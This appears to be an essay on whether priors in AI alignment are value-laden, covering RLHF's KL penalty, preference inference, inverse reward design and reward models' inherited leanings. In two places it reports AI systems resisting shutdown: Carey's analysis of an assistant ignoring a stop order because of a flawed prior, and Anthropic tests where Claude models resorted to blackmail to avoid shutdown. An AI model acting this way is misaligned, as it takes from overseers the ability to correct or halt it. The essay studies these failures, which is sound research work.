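These arguments do not apply equally to everything that alignment researchers call a prior.

A prior can be a belief about facts, such as a developer's assumption that raters click on the answer they meant to choose 95% of the time. Jeffrey's proposal works best for priors of this sort. The researcher can publish a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rival does, and let readers supply their own priors. Bayes' rule multiplies each reader's prior odds by that ratio. If the ratio is 6, a reader who began with even odds should end up at 86%, and one who began at 1 to 9 should end up at 40%. Regulators of drug trials already have experience with factual priors. The proposal runs into trouble when the ratio comes from a model with built-in priorities that nobody can remove, as Parker and Winsberg warn.

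A prior about what people want is still a belief, even though its subject is values. A developer does not have to take a side to estimate how many users want blunt criticism of their writing, just as an atheist can estimate how many people in a country pray. Jeffrey's proposal still works to that extent. But the estimate depends on who counts as a user, and on whether "want" means what people choose in the moment or what they would choose after some thought. Behaviour alone may not reveal what users want, however much of it the developer observes.

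Even a perfect estimate would leave a decision to make. Suppose a developer knows that 70% of users want blunt criticism and 30% want gentle criticism. The model could always be blunt, be blunt 70% of the time, or ask each user first. Jeffrey's scientist gives the probability to a doctor or a vet, who decides what to do with it, but a chatbot has to produce an answer. Unless it lets the user choose, its developer has made the decision through the training objective.

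The KL penalty expresses a preference for staying near a given model. The reference policy takes the prior's place in the formula, but the 10% it gives to answer B is only the rate at which that model produces B, not an estimate of how likely B is to be correct or how many people want it. The number may describe that model accurately, but using it to anchor a second model is a decision about how the second model should behave.

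More data reduces the influence of an analyst's prior, but not that of the KL penalty. Suppose an analyst is comparing two hypotheses, that 70% of people prefer B and that only 30% do, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 against the first. If seven people out of ten choose B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 77%, and if 70 out of 100 do, it becomes practically certain. Some defenders of the value-free ideal therefore argue that people with different priors will agree in the long run. Brown replies that policy can't wait that long. The KL penalty produces no such convergence, because more comparisons make the estimate of the reward gap more precise but do not change the gap itself. At β = 1, the ideal solution in the earlier example gives B 21% of the time whether the developer collects ten thousand comparisons or ten million.

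Jeffrey's proposal does not apply to the penalty, because there is no probability to report. In Jeffrey's division of labour, β belongs with the values that decision-makers supply, because it sets how much reward to give up for closeness to the reference. In the earlier example, raising B from 10% to 70% is worth the penalty only if β is below about 0.49. A developer could give customers the reward model and the reference policy and let them choose β, but that would only move the decision from the developer to the customers.

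The best reply for the engineering view is that staying close to the reference is only a safeguard against an unreliable reward model. On this account, β rests on a factual belief about how fast the reward model's errors grow, which researchers can measure. This is a good reply for many uses of the penalty, but not all, because Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to help define the task.

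But even as a safeguard, β trades one kind of error against another. If it is too low, the policy exploits mistakes in the reward model, and if it is too high, the policy fails to reflect things people want. Measuring how often each error happens at a given setting doesn't determine how many unmet preferences are worth tolerating to prevent one exploited mistake. This is close to Rudner's original problem, and the answer should presumably differ between medical advice and light verse.

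### Value-laden, arbitrary and wrong

A choice is arbitrary if nobody has a good reason for it, whether or not it depends on values. The random seed for a training run is arbitrary and usually has nothing to do with values. Rudner's high standard of evidence for a drug depends heavily on values, but there is a good reason for it. A developer who copies β from someone else's code may have chosen it arbitrarily and still affected which preferences the model follows.

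Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend the value-free ideal partly by arguing that scientists' standards of evidence are not arbitrary in any sense that would support Rudner's conclusion. All scientific knowledge is fallible, but in their view this does not imply that social values have to make up for what the evidence lacks. Relying on social values could make things worse, since disagreements about them are harder to settle than disagreements about evidence. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that values must decide whatever the data leave open. It has less force when the KL penalty is used to state how a model should behave, because the developer is then not trying to find out whether something is true.

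Writers also disagree about how much "value-laden" covers. Sterkenburg describes a program from 1989 that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers could not train it directly on the number of mistakes, because their training method needed a score that changed smoothly, so they used the squared error instead. Their reason was practical rather than epistemic, but it is hard to see an ethical judgment in it. Brown counts practical considerations as values, while some defenders of the value-free ideal distinguish the two. On Brown's usage, nearly every engineering setting is value-laden, so calling β value-laden is not very informative. The claim is more interesting if it means that the choice affects people in ways they would disagree about.

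Calling a prior value-laden does not imply that it is wrong. If a developer assumes that raters misclick 5% of the time and the true figure is 25%, the assumption is wrong whether or not values influenced it. A preference can also be bad without involving a factual error. A base model that reproduces insults exactly as often as they appear online is an accurate model of online text, but few people would want an assistant's use of insults to stay close to the base model's.

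## Whether behaviour alone can reveal what people want

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no amount of watching people can settle what they want. If it could be settled that way, the choice of prior would affect only how fast a system learned it.

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person is trying to achieve by observing what they do. RLHF is closely related because it also infers what people want from their choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what observing behaviour can establish without such an assumption.

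### Any goal fits any behaviour

A person can be modelled as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, is how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into actions, and it includes the person's skill, carelessness and biases. Together they produce the policy π, which lists what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π.

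Suppose a program can perfectly predict what a person will do, so that watching them more would add nothing. To infer what the person wants, it must still split their policy, π, into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

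Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two reward functions may also have the same best actions in one environment, but researchers can tell them apart by watching a perfect planner in enough other environments. This doesn't work here, because π already covers every situation and the planner may be far from perfect.

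Take Maria, who watches videos until two most nights and says at breakfast that she wishes she had gone to bed at eleven. Most people would conclude that she wants to sleep but has little self-control late at night. Three stranger explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

- Maria wants to do exactly what she does, including the complaining, and she pursues this goal perfectly.
- Maria's goal is the exact opposite, so each thing she does is what she least wants, and she unfailingly picks the worst option.
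- Maria has no goal. Her planner would produce the late nights and the complaints whatever she valued.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. They all predict the same behaviour as the ordinary explanation, but they imply very different actions for an assistant. If Maria wants what she does, the assistant should start the next video. If she wants the opposite, it should try to reverse nearly everything she does, and if she wants nothing, all its actions are equally good. Her complaint at breakfast does not show which explanation is right, because speech is also behaviour. The assistant needs some reason to treat what she says in the morning as better evidence than what she does at midnight.

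### Why more data may not help

In the language of probability, the chance of seeing a policy, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all possible planners. The formula has no value until somebody supplies P(p), a prior over how people turn wants into actions. This prior also determines how much can be learned from more data.

Suppose an analyst thinks Maria is equally likely to prefer late videos or sleep, and assumes a 10% chance that she acts against her preference on any given night. If these slips are independent, ten late nights in a row make the odds about 3.5 billion to one (9 to the tenth power) that she prefers videos. A second analyst also assumes a 10% chance of error but thinks it is a fixed trait, so that one person in ten always acts against their own preference late at night. This analyst's odds are 9 to 1 after one late night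 and remain 9 to 1 after a thousand.

The analysts disagree about whether mistakes repeat. Decades of research on cognitive bias have found that many human mistakes do. But counting Maria's mistakes requires first deciding which of her choices were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. They also use an earlier theorem to quantify the danger. Whatever a wholly ignorant program does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

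### Whether simplicity can decide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out the degenerate explanations of Maria's behaviour, even though they sound contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

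If a planner and reward function fit Maria's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a programmer can build each degenerate pair from a description of her behaviour and a few extra instructions, such as "whatever she does earns one point", so the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible.

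The ordinary explanation of a person's behaviour probably needs more detail, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's biases would have to include many such details.

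Even if the ordinary explanation turned out to be the shortest, its opposite would be only slightly longer. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a person's goals from their exact opposites.

These results on simplicity are less secure than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call them semi-formal because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the ordinary explanation of Maria is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which basic operations are short, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as reasonable.

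The claim that the ordinary explanation is longer is only a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that generates Maria's may work by simulating something like real wants and biases. In that case the degenerate explanations, which have to include her behaviour, would be slightly longer than the ordinary one. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so even ten extra bits make an explanation start out about a thousand times less likely. This helps, but whether the mirror image is a few bits longer or shorter may depend on whether the language happens to count rewards or costs.

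A sceptic could also object that the argument would rule out physics. One can describe the universe as starting from an empty void, under a law that lists everything that happens afterwards, yet physicists have still found better laws. A likely reply is that physicists mainly need theories that predict well. Every explanation of Maria predicts her behaviour equally well, but an assistant acting on her behalf needs to know her actual reward function.

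Evidence about what happens in a person's brain might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Anyone who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which, but only if they knew what each step referred to, and the steps are not labelled in her brain.

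### A slightly wrong model of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people want, or how rational they are, that observation cannot supply. In practice, every system that learns from people makes some. If a roughly correct assumption led to a roughly correct reward function, developers could start with an assumption from psychology and improve it over time.

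Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this idea mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They asked how wrong a program's inferred reward function could be if the program used a fixed model of how wants lead to actions and that model was slightly off. Their measure of error is zero when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and one when they are exact opposites.

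The model's discount rate sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed rate differs from the true one at all, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large. The same holds if the program is even slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

A made-up example helps explain why. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus of 980 for entering a certain café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A program that assumes each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.98 values the penalty at 980, so the two cancel out. On that assumption they would not affect behaviour, so reward functions with and without them fit the observations equally well, and the program may infer either. But if the person's true rate is 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 and each visit has a net value of −10. If both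 amounts were a million times larger, avoiding the café would outweigh everything else the person wants.

These are worst cases. A program could exclude reward functions with enormous positive and negative rewards that cancel out, and Skalse and Abate suggest that such restrictions might avoid some of the problem. Whoever imposes them must be confident that they don't exclude what the person really wants, which again requires a prior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. That is encouraging for an engineering solution, but estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and many psychologists doubt that people use a constant rate.

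Skalse and Abate also found that one kind of error is harmless. Boltzmann rationality, a standard model, assumes that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. Bradley-Terry is the version with two options. If the program uses the wrong rate of mistakes, it scales all the rewards by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

RLHF has only some of this protection, because the KL penalty makes the size of the rewards matter. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the trained model gave B 21% of the time at β = 1. If the raters were careless and the true gap in scores was twice what the formula inferred, a model trained on the corrected scores would give B 38% of the time.

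Other researchers try to estimate preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for language models playing three games that set private gain against the common good. Its model allowed for discounting, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional random choices. It predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and a version fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others.

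Good predictions cannot confirm that the split between wants and errors is right, since degenerate explanations predict just as well. Abels and colleagues could also compare the inferred preferences with the 24 different sets of priorities they had instructed the language models to adopt. The two broadly matched, with some divergences. Nobody has a written list of a human's priorities to make the same comparison. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, also assumes that both the person and the program know how the environment works, one of the assumptions Skalse and Abate found to be fragile.

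### Terrain that the designer never considered

Even a correct model of behaviour leaves uncertainty about what people want in situations where there is no behaviour to observe. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the standard models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does no harm if a system uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it. They could not guarantee this in a new environment. The system then depends on its default reward estimate, the value it gives an outcome on which it has little or no human feedback.

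In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a simulated robot whose designer, Alice, expects it to cross dirt and grass on the way to a target. She writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot encounters lava, the function still returns a number, but that number is meaningless because Alice never considered lava. A robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava.

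Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she probably wrote something that leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k · V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on the true reward in the training environment, and k is how competent the robot assumes Alice to be. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward.

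The training environment had no lava, so V is the same whether Alice hates lava, loves it or doesn't care. What she wrote is therefore no evidence of how she feels about lava, and the robot's beliefs about it depend entirely on its prior. If the prior gave even odds that lava was worth −10 or +10, the odds stay even.

A robot that maximised its expected reward would then treat lava as worth zero and might cross it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made their robot cautious by having it consider a sample of reward functions that fitted the evidence and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

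Caution brings a new difficulty, because only the difference between the values of road and lava is meaningful, and either value can be set to zero. The table shows the same beliefs under both choices.

| Zero point | Option | If lava is bad | If lava is good | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | Lava | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Lava | Road | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Lava | Lava | 0 | 0 | 0 |

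The cautious robot stays on the road if road is set to zero, but drives into the lava if lava is set to zero, because the worst outcome on the road is then missing something ten points better. Its beliefs are the same in both cases. The zero point of the scores makes no difference in ordinary RLHF, but a cautious planner needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse its decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. If the robot compares each path with its starting state, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If it compares paths with the terrain it would have crossed in training, it tries to behave as it did there. The third baseline adjusts for how much reward was available across all possible paths. The training baseline worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The researchers expected the best choice of baseline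 to depend on the situation.

Similarly, a cautious chatbot would fall back on its baseline whenever it was unsure what people wanted. That baseline could be a refusal or the reference policy's usual answer, and whoever picks it decides which of the two counts as safe.

The method also can't recover a true reward that its prior excludes, and a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. How much gold to give up to avoid a given amount of lava is a question of inductive risk. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) reduces the loss from this caution by having the system ask people about unfamiliar features and stay cautious until it has learned the answers. The caution is then temporary, provided somebody is available to answer before the system has to act.

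### Compared with what?

Researchers who study side effects face the choice of baseline more directly. They want a robot to do its job without disturbing anything else, but can't list everything it should leave alone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the robot's reward a penalty that grows as the world departs from a baseline state. This resembles the KL penalty, except that it measures change in the world rather than in a model's answers.

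An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with this baseline using a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nothing can restore the starting state, so the robot has a reason to take the dish off the belt. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that two of the three penalties DeepMind's researchers tested with this baseline made the robot interfere.

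They can instead compare the world with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken had the robot done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the robot has a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

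Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline that resets at every step and compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes both incentives. On its own, it misses delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a conveyor belt, so they also simulate what would happen if the robot took each action and then stopped.

In the sushi case, the researchers had to judge which behaviour was undesirable, as well as what the robot caused and what would have happened anyway. An engineer could fairly say that the baseline's purpose is to separate those two, and so the right baseline is a matter of fact. But if the dish were contaminated, most people would want the robot to take it off the belt, and a baseline that made it do so would look better.

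Choosing how to measure departures raises the same issue. One measure that Krakovna and colleagues reject penalizes the robot as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The measure they propose calculates how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, then averages the results. It weights all states equally, though people care about some far more than others.

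### When correction depends on the prior

Developers might accept a doubtful prior if people could correct the system later. Earlier theorems gave some grounds for this by showing that a system unsure what people want has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that it is about to do something they dislike. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the theorems assume the system's beliefs about people are sound.

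In one of Carey's examples, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, and the assistant does not know which. A sign error in its code makes it value the action at either 2 or 54 instead. Because both values are positive, nothing the person tells it can change its decision, so it ignores an order to shut down. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

Suppose an assistant assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its plan being harmful, and assumes that people give the wrong order 1% of the time. An order to stop raises the probability of harm about a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand. If the plan is worth 2 when harmless and −50 when harmful, its expected value is still about 1.99, so the assistant carries on despite the order.

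Carey recommends a small shutdown mechanism that works even if the prior is wrong. This is probably a good engineering solution, but it protects people by making the decision independent of the prior.

### What people already assume about one another

People constantly infer each other's wants, and they often agree. Nobody thinks a chess player who blunders away a queen wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to human observers too. They hope a small set of such assumptions would be enough for a program to infer the rest from data.

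The best reply for the engineering view is that the assumptions are widely shared. If they are, finding them is a task for psychology, and a developer who builds them in is not imposing a personal opinion. A base model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of them already. The reply works well against the degenerate explanations, which almost nobody would accept.

People's agreement about how to interpret behaviour has limits, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's accounts of their own values can even depend on the order of the questions they are asked.

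Some people may also have no settled preference for their behaviour to reveal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that people who provide preference data often have to choose between options they can't compare, because each is better in a different respect. If raters split evenly, a Bradley-Terry model would rate the two options as equally good, even if every rater was torn. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences as they go, from memory, social context and their sense of who they are. If so, the way a developer asks a question partly shapes the preference that people form in answering it.

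The disputed cases matter because whether a system helps people or manipulates them depends on whether their choices reflect wants or mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. The sales figures fit both the assumption that people buy what they want, in which case the system has served them well, and the assumption that the advertisement overrode their judgment, in which case it has exploited them.

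Maria's case is less extreme, but reasonable people could disagree about whether an assistant should act on what she wants at midnight or what she wants at breakfast. Asking her might not settle it, since her answer could depend on the time of day.

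## Whether preference data override the starting model

If a system can't learn what people want without a prior, it matters how long the prior's influence lasts. Preference training could in principle override a reward model's initial leanings, because the model's starting weights, unlike the KL penalty, act somewhat like an analyst's prior, which more data can outweigh. Developers could then choose a starting model on cost and accuracy alone. Researchers have now run experiments on how much data is needed to override those leanings.

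### Ten public reward models

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks such models by how well they pick the better of two answers. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored single words as replies to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst.

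The words came from dictionaries in which experts had sorted vocabulary by the values it expresses. One dictionary covers agency and communion, two dimensions long studied in psychology. Agency concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom") and communion concerns relationships ("love", "family").

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The average rankings differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. If the rankings followed bell curves, the two curves would overlap by more than 80%.

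The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which helps to rule out the explanation that Gemma-based models give the word "love" a high score whatever the question. Results from a second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, were less consistent. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, so those results may have little to do with what the models treat as good.

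The difference between the two model families is also relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the top scorers in both. On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

*Reward model interpretability via optimal and pessimal tokens* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, examined ten leading reward models. It estimated that the starting model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked their vocabularies. Other factors, including the preference data, account for the rest.

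### Tracing the difference to the base models

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting models, so Christian and colleagues also compared two of the underlying language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Language models don't produce reward scores, but they give every possible next word a probability, and those probabilities showed the same split. The split appeared in the base models as well as the instruction-tuned versions, so Google's and Meta's own preference training can't be its only source.

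They also turned the RLHF formula around. With two finished models, π₁ and π₂, one can solve for the reward that would turn the first into the second:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The raw log ratio gives too much importance to junk. A word fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under the first model and one in a billion under the second has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that rises from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The word then scores 0.63 and the fragment almost nothing.

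To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure identified those words. Then they calculated what reward would make Gemma 2 answer the question about the greatest thing ever as Llama 3.2 does. "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 entries that the two vocabularies share, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love".

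"Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with the size of either model, which counts against the idea that the difference is limited to small models.

### Training on identical data

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, with the same data and settings for both. They used two non-overlapping preference datasets. One had about 77,000 comparisons, and they drew subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 from the other.

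On the 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The two models moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "decision".

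The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data did. Narrowing the gap between Llama and Gemma takes an estimated 100,000 preference comparisons or more. Other results were less encouraging.

| Starting models | Preference comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower than at the start, but open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
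| Qwen and Llama | 77,000 | No narrower, perhaps wider |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Open |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | More than 630,000 | Wide |

A hundred thousand comparisons is not many for a large developer. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same prompt partly repeat one another. If the result for Llama and Gemma held generally, an engineer could argue that large developers already collect enough data to deal with the problem.

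Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and the largest portion of data did not bring it into line with Llama. This result makes it harder to claim that preference data override the starting model. More data might have brought Qwen into line, but no single number of comparisons works for every starting model.

The comparison with more than 630,000 examples is weaker evidence than it looks because it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method. It involves public reward models that Rui Yang and colleagues trained in 2024 with their own method, which kept the layer that predicts text and penalised changes that would harm the model's ability to write. This may also have preserved the model's original leanings. Yang and colleagues designed the method to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar text. If it also preserved a preference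 for love or freedom, a purely technical decision had a side effect on values.

There are other reasons for caution. All 54 prompts reword two questions, and nearly all the evidence comes from one-word answers, though the 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of up to about nine word fragments. The controlled runs used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and tracked only agency and communion. They appear to include one run per setting, so they give little idea of how much results vary by chance. Christian and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. Training the whole network might remove more of the inherited leaning.

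The starting model's leaning lasts, which is unsurprising because most preference data presumably concern ordinary requests, such as summaries and recipes, rather than whether love matters more than freedom. A hundred thousand comparisons may include only a few that bear on that question.

### From reward models to trained policies

A reward model's leanings affect users only if the model that users talk to acquires them. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested policies during preference training with a task psychologists designed to study politeness. In one scenario, someone who baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The expert privately rates it from one to five stars and must answer with one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing".

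Murthy and colleagues used a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to conveying the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across. They trained two starting models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, on each of two feedback datasets with each of two algorithms.

As one would expect, Qwen and Llama both gave more weight to information after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and more weight to the listener's feelings after training on an Anthropic dataset that emphasises harmlessness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, whatever the data and algorithm. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' profiles shifted without converging.

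The exception is a 0-to-1 estimate of how far the speaker wants to seem informative instead of kind. Direct preference optimisation left Qwen close to 1 and Llama lower, but all four reinforcement learning runs ended at about 0.7. Those four runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, one of the Llama-based models that Christian and colleagues examined. The Qwen policies may therefore have moved partly toward leanings that ArmoRM inherited from Llama, although this experiment cannot show that.

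Like the controlled runs on reward models, these runs began with models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, and each made only one pass through the preference data. Longer training might bring the profiles closer together. Murthy and colleagues also found that simple instructions to be informative or to be kind changed the choices of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI more than similar instructions changed people's. An inherited leaning is therefore a default that matters most when neither the developer nor the user has said what they want.

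### Political opinions before and after training

Many studies have found that chatbots lean to the left politically, and much of this leaning seems to exist before raters judge any answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared open models with their training text on eight policy issues and found that the political skew of the text correlated strongly with the positions of most base models.

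Developers can shift a starting model's political leaning if they try. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) trained Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on policy statements labelled as left or right. The training changed the models' answers in five languages, and had more effect toward the right because the models already leaned left. When asked for longer opinionated summaries, however, almost all the models still leaned left, including most of those trained toward the right. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with reinforcement learning. It trained models to answer political questions as particular people or groups would, and the answers improved but some bias remained.

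Preference training may also change a model's answers without changing its internal workings. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a base model with its preference-trained version and concludes that training made the model only superficially neutral and left its internal partisan structure intact. If so, the old leaning could return in situations the training did not cover.

Preference training does seem to override the variety of opinion in a base model. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues that base models reflect values across countries better than post-trained models do. To try to recover this variety, Mahbub and colleagues had a base model guess how people in a given country would answer survey questions, kept the set of guesses that fitted together best, and gave those guesses to a chat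 model as examples. The chat model then predicted the most common answer to new questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from real surveys. The method improved predictions a good deal for Turkey and Jordan, but not noticeably for Nigeria or Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

Together, these studies suggest that ordinary preference training may be better at narrowing a model's range of opinions than at moving the centre of that range. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and measures.

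Sycophancy, or going along with a user who is wrong, is another trait that people often attribute to preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at each stage of training. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, switched from right answers to wrong ones 66% of the time as a base model. The rate fell to 25% after mid-training, an extra round of training on selected text, and rose to 53% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then lowered it to 48%, and the final model's rate was 43%. The stages before preference training changed the rate far more than the preference data did.

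### How far later training carries over

Laboratories have also asked whether deliberate alignment training affects behaviour in situations unlike the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down. They attributed the behaviour largely to a gap in the alignment data, most of which consisted of ordinary chats and included no examples of an AI agent using tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent in the tests, it fell back on a "pretraining prior" that included expectations about AI from science fiction. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

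The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined similar temptations, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples by the scores of Anthropic's preference model (its reward model for human preferences) worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model was poorly calibrated about proper behaviour in such settings. It still produced scores, much as the reward model in the earlier example would for the unrated answer C.

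Examples that included ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%. So did a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, even though the conversations looked nothing like the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the prior directly. Before fine-tuning, they trained a base model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. With a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

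Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different specifications and then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification their documents described. The effect of the fine-tuning data therefore depended on the starting point the researchers had chosen for each model.

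Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarises one laboratory's experience, but that laboratory has a strong incentive to make the training work.

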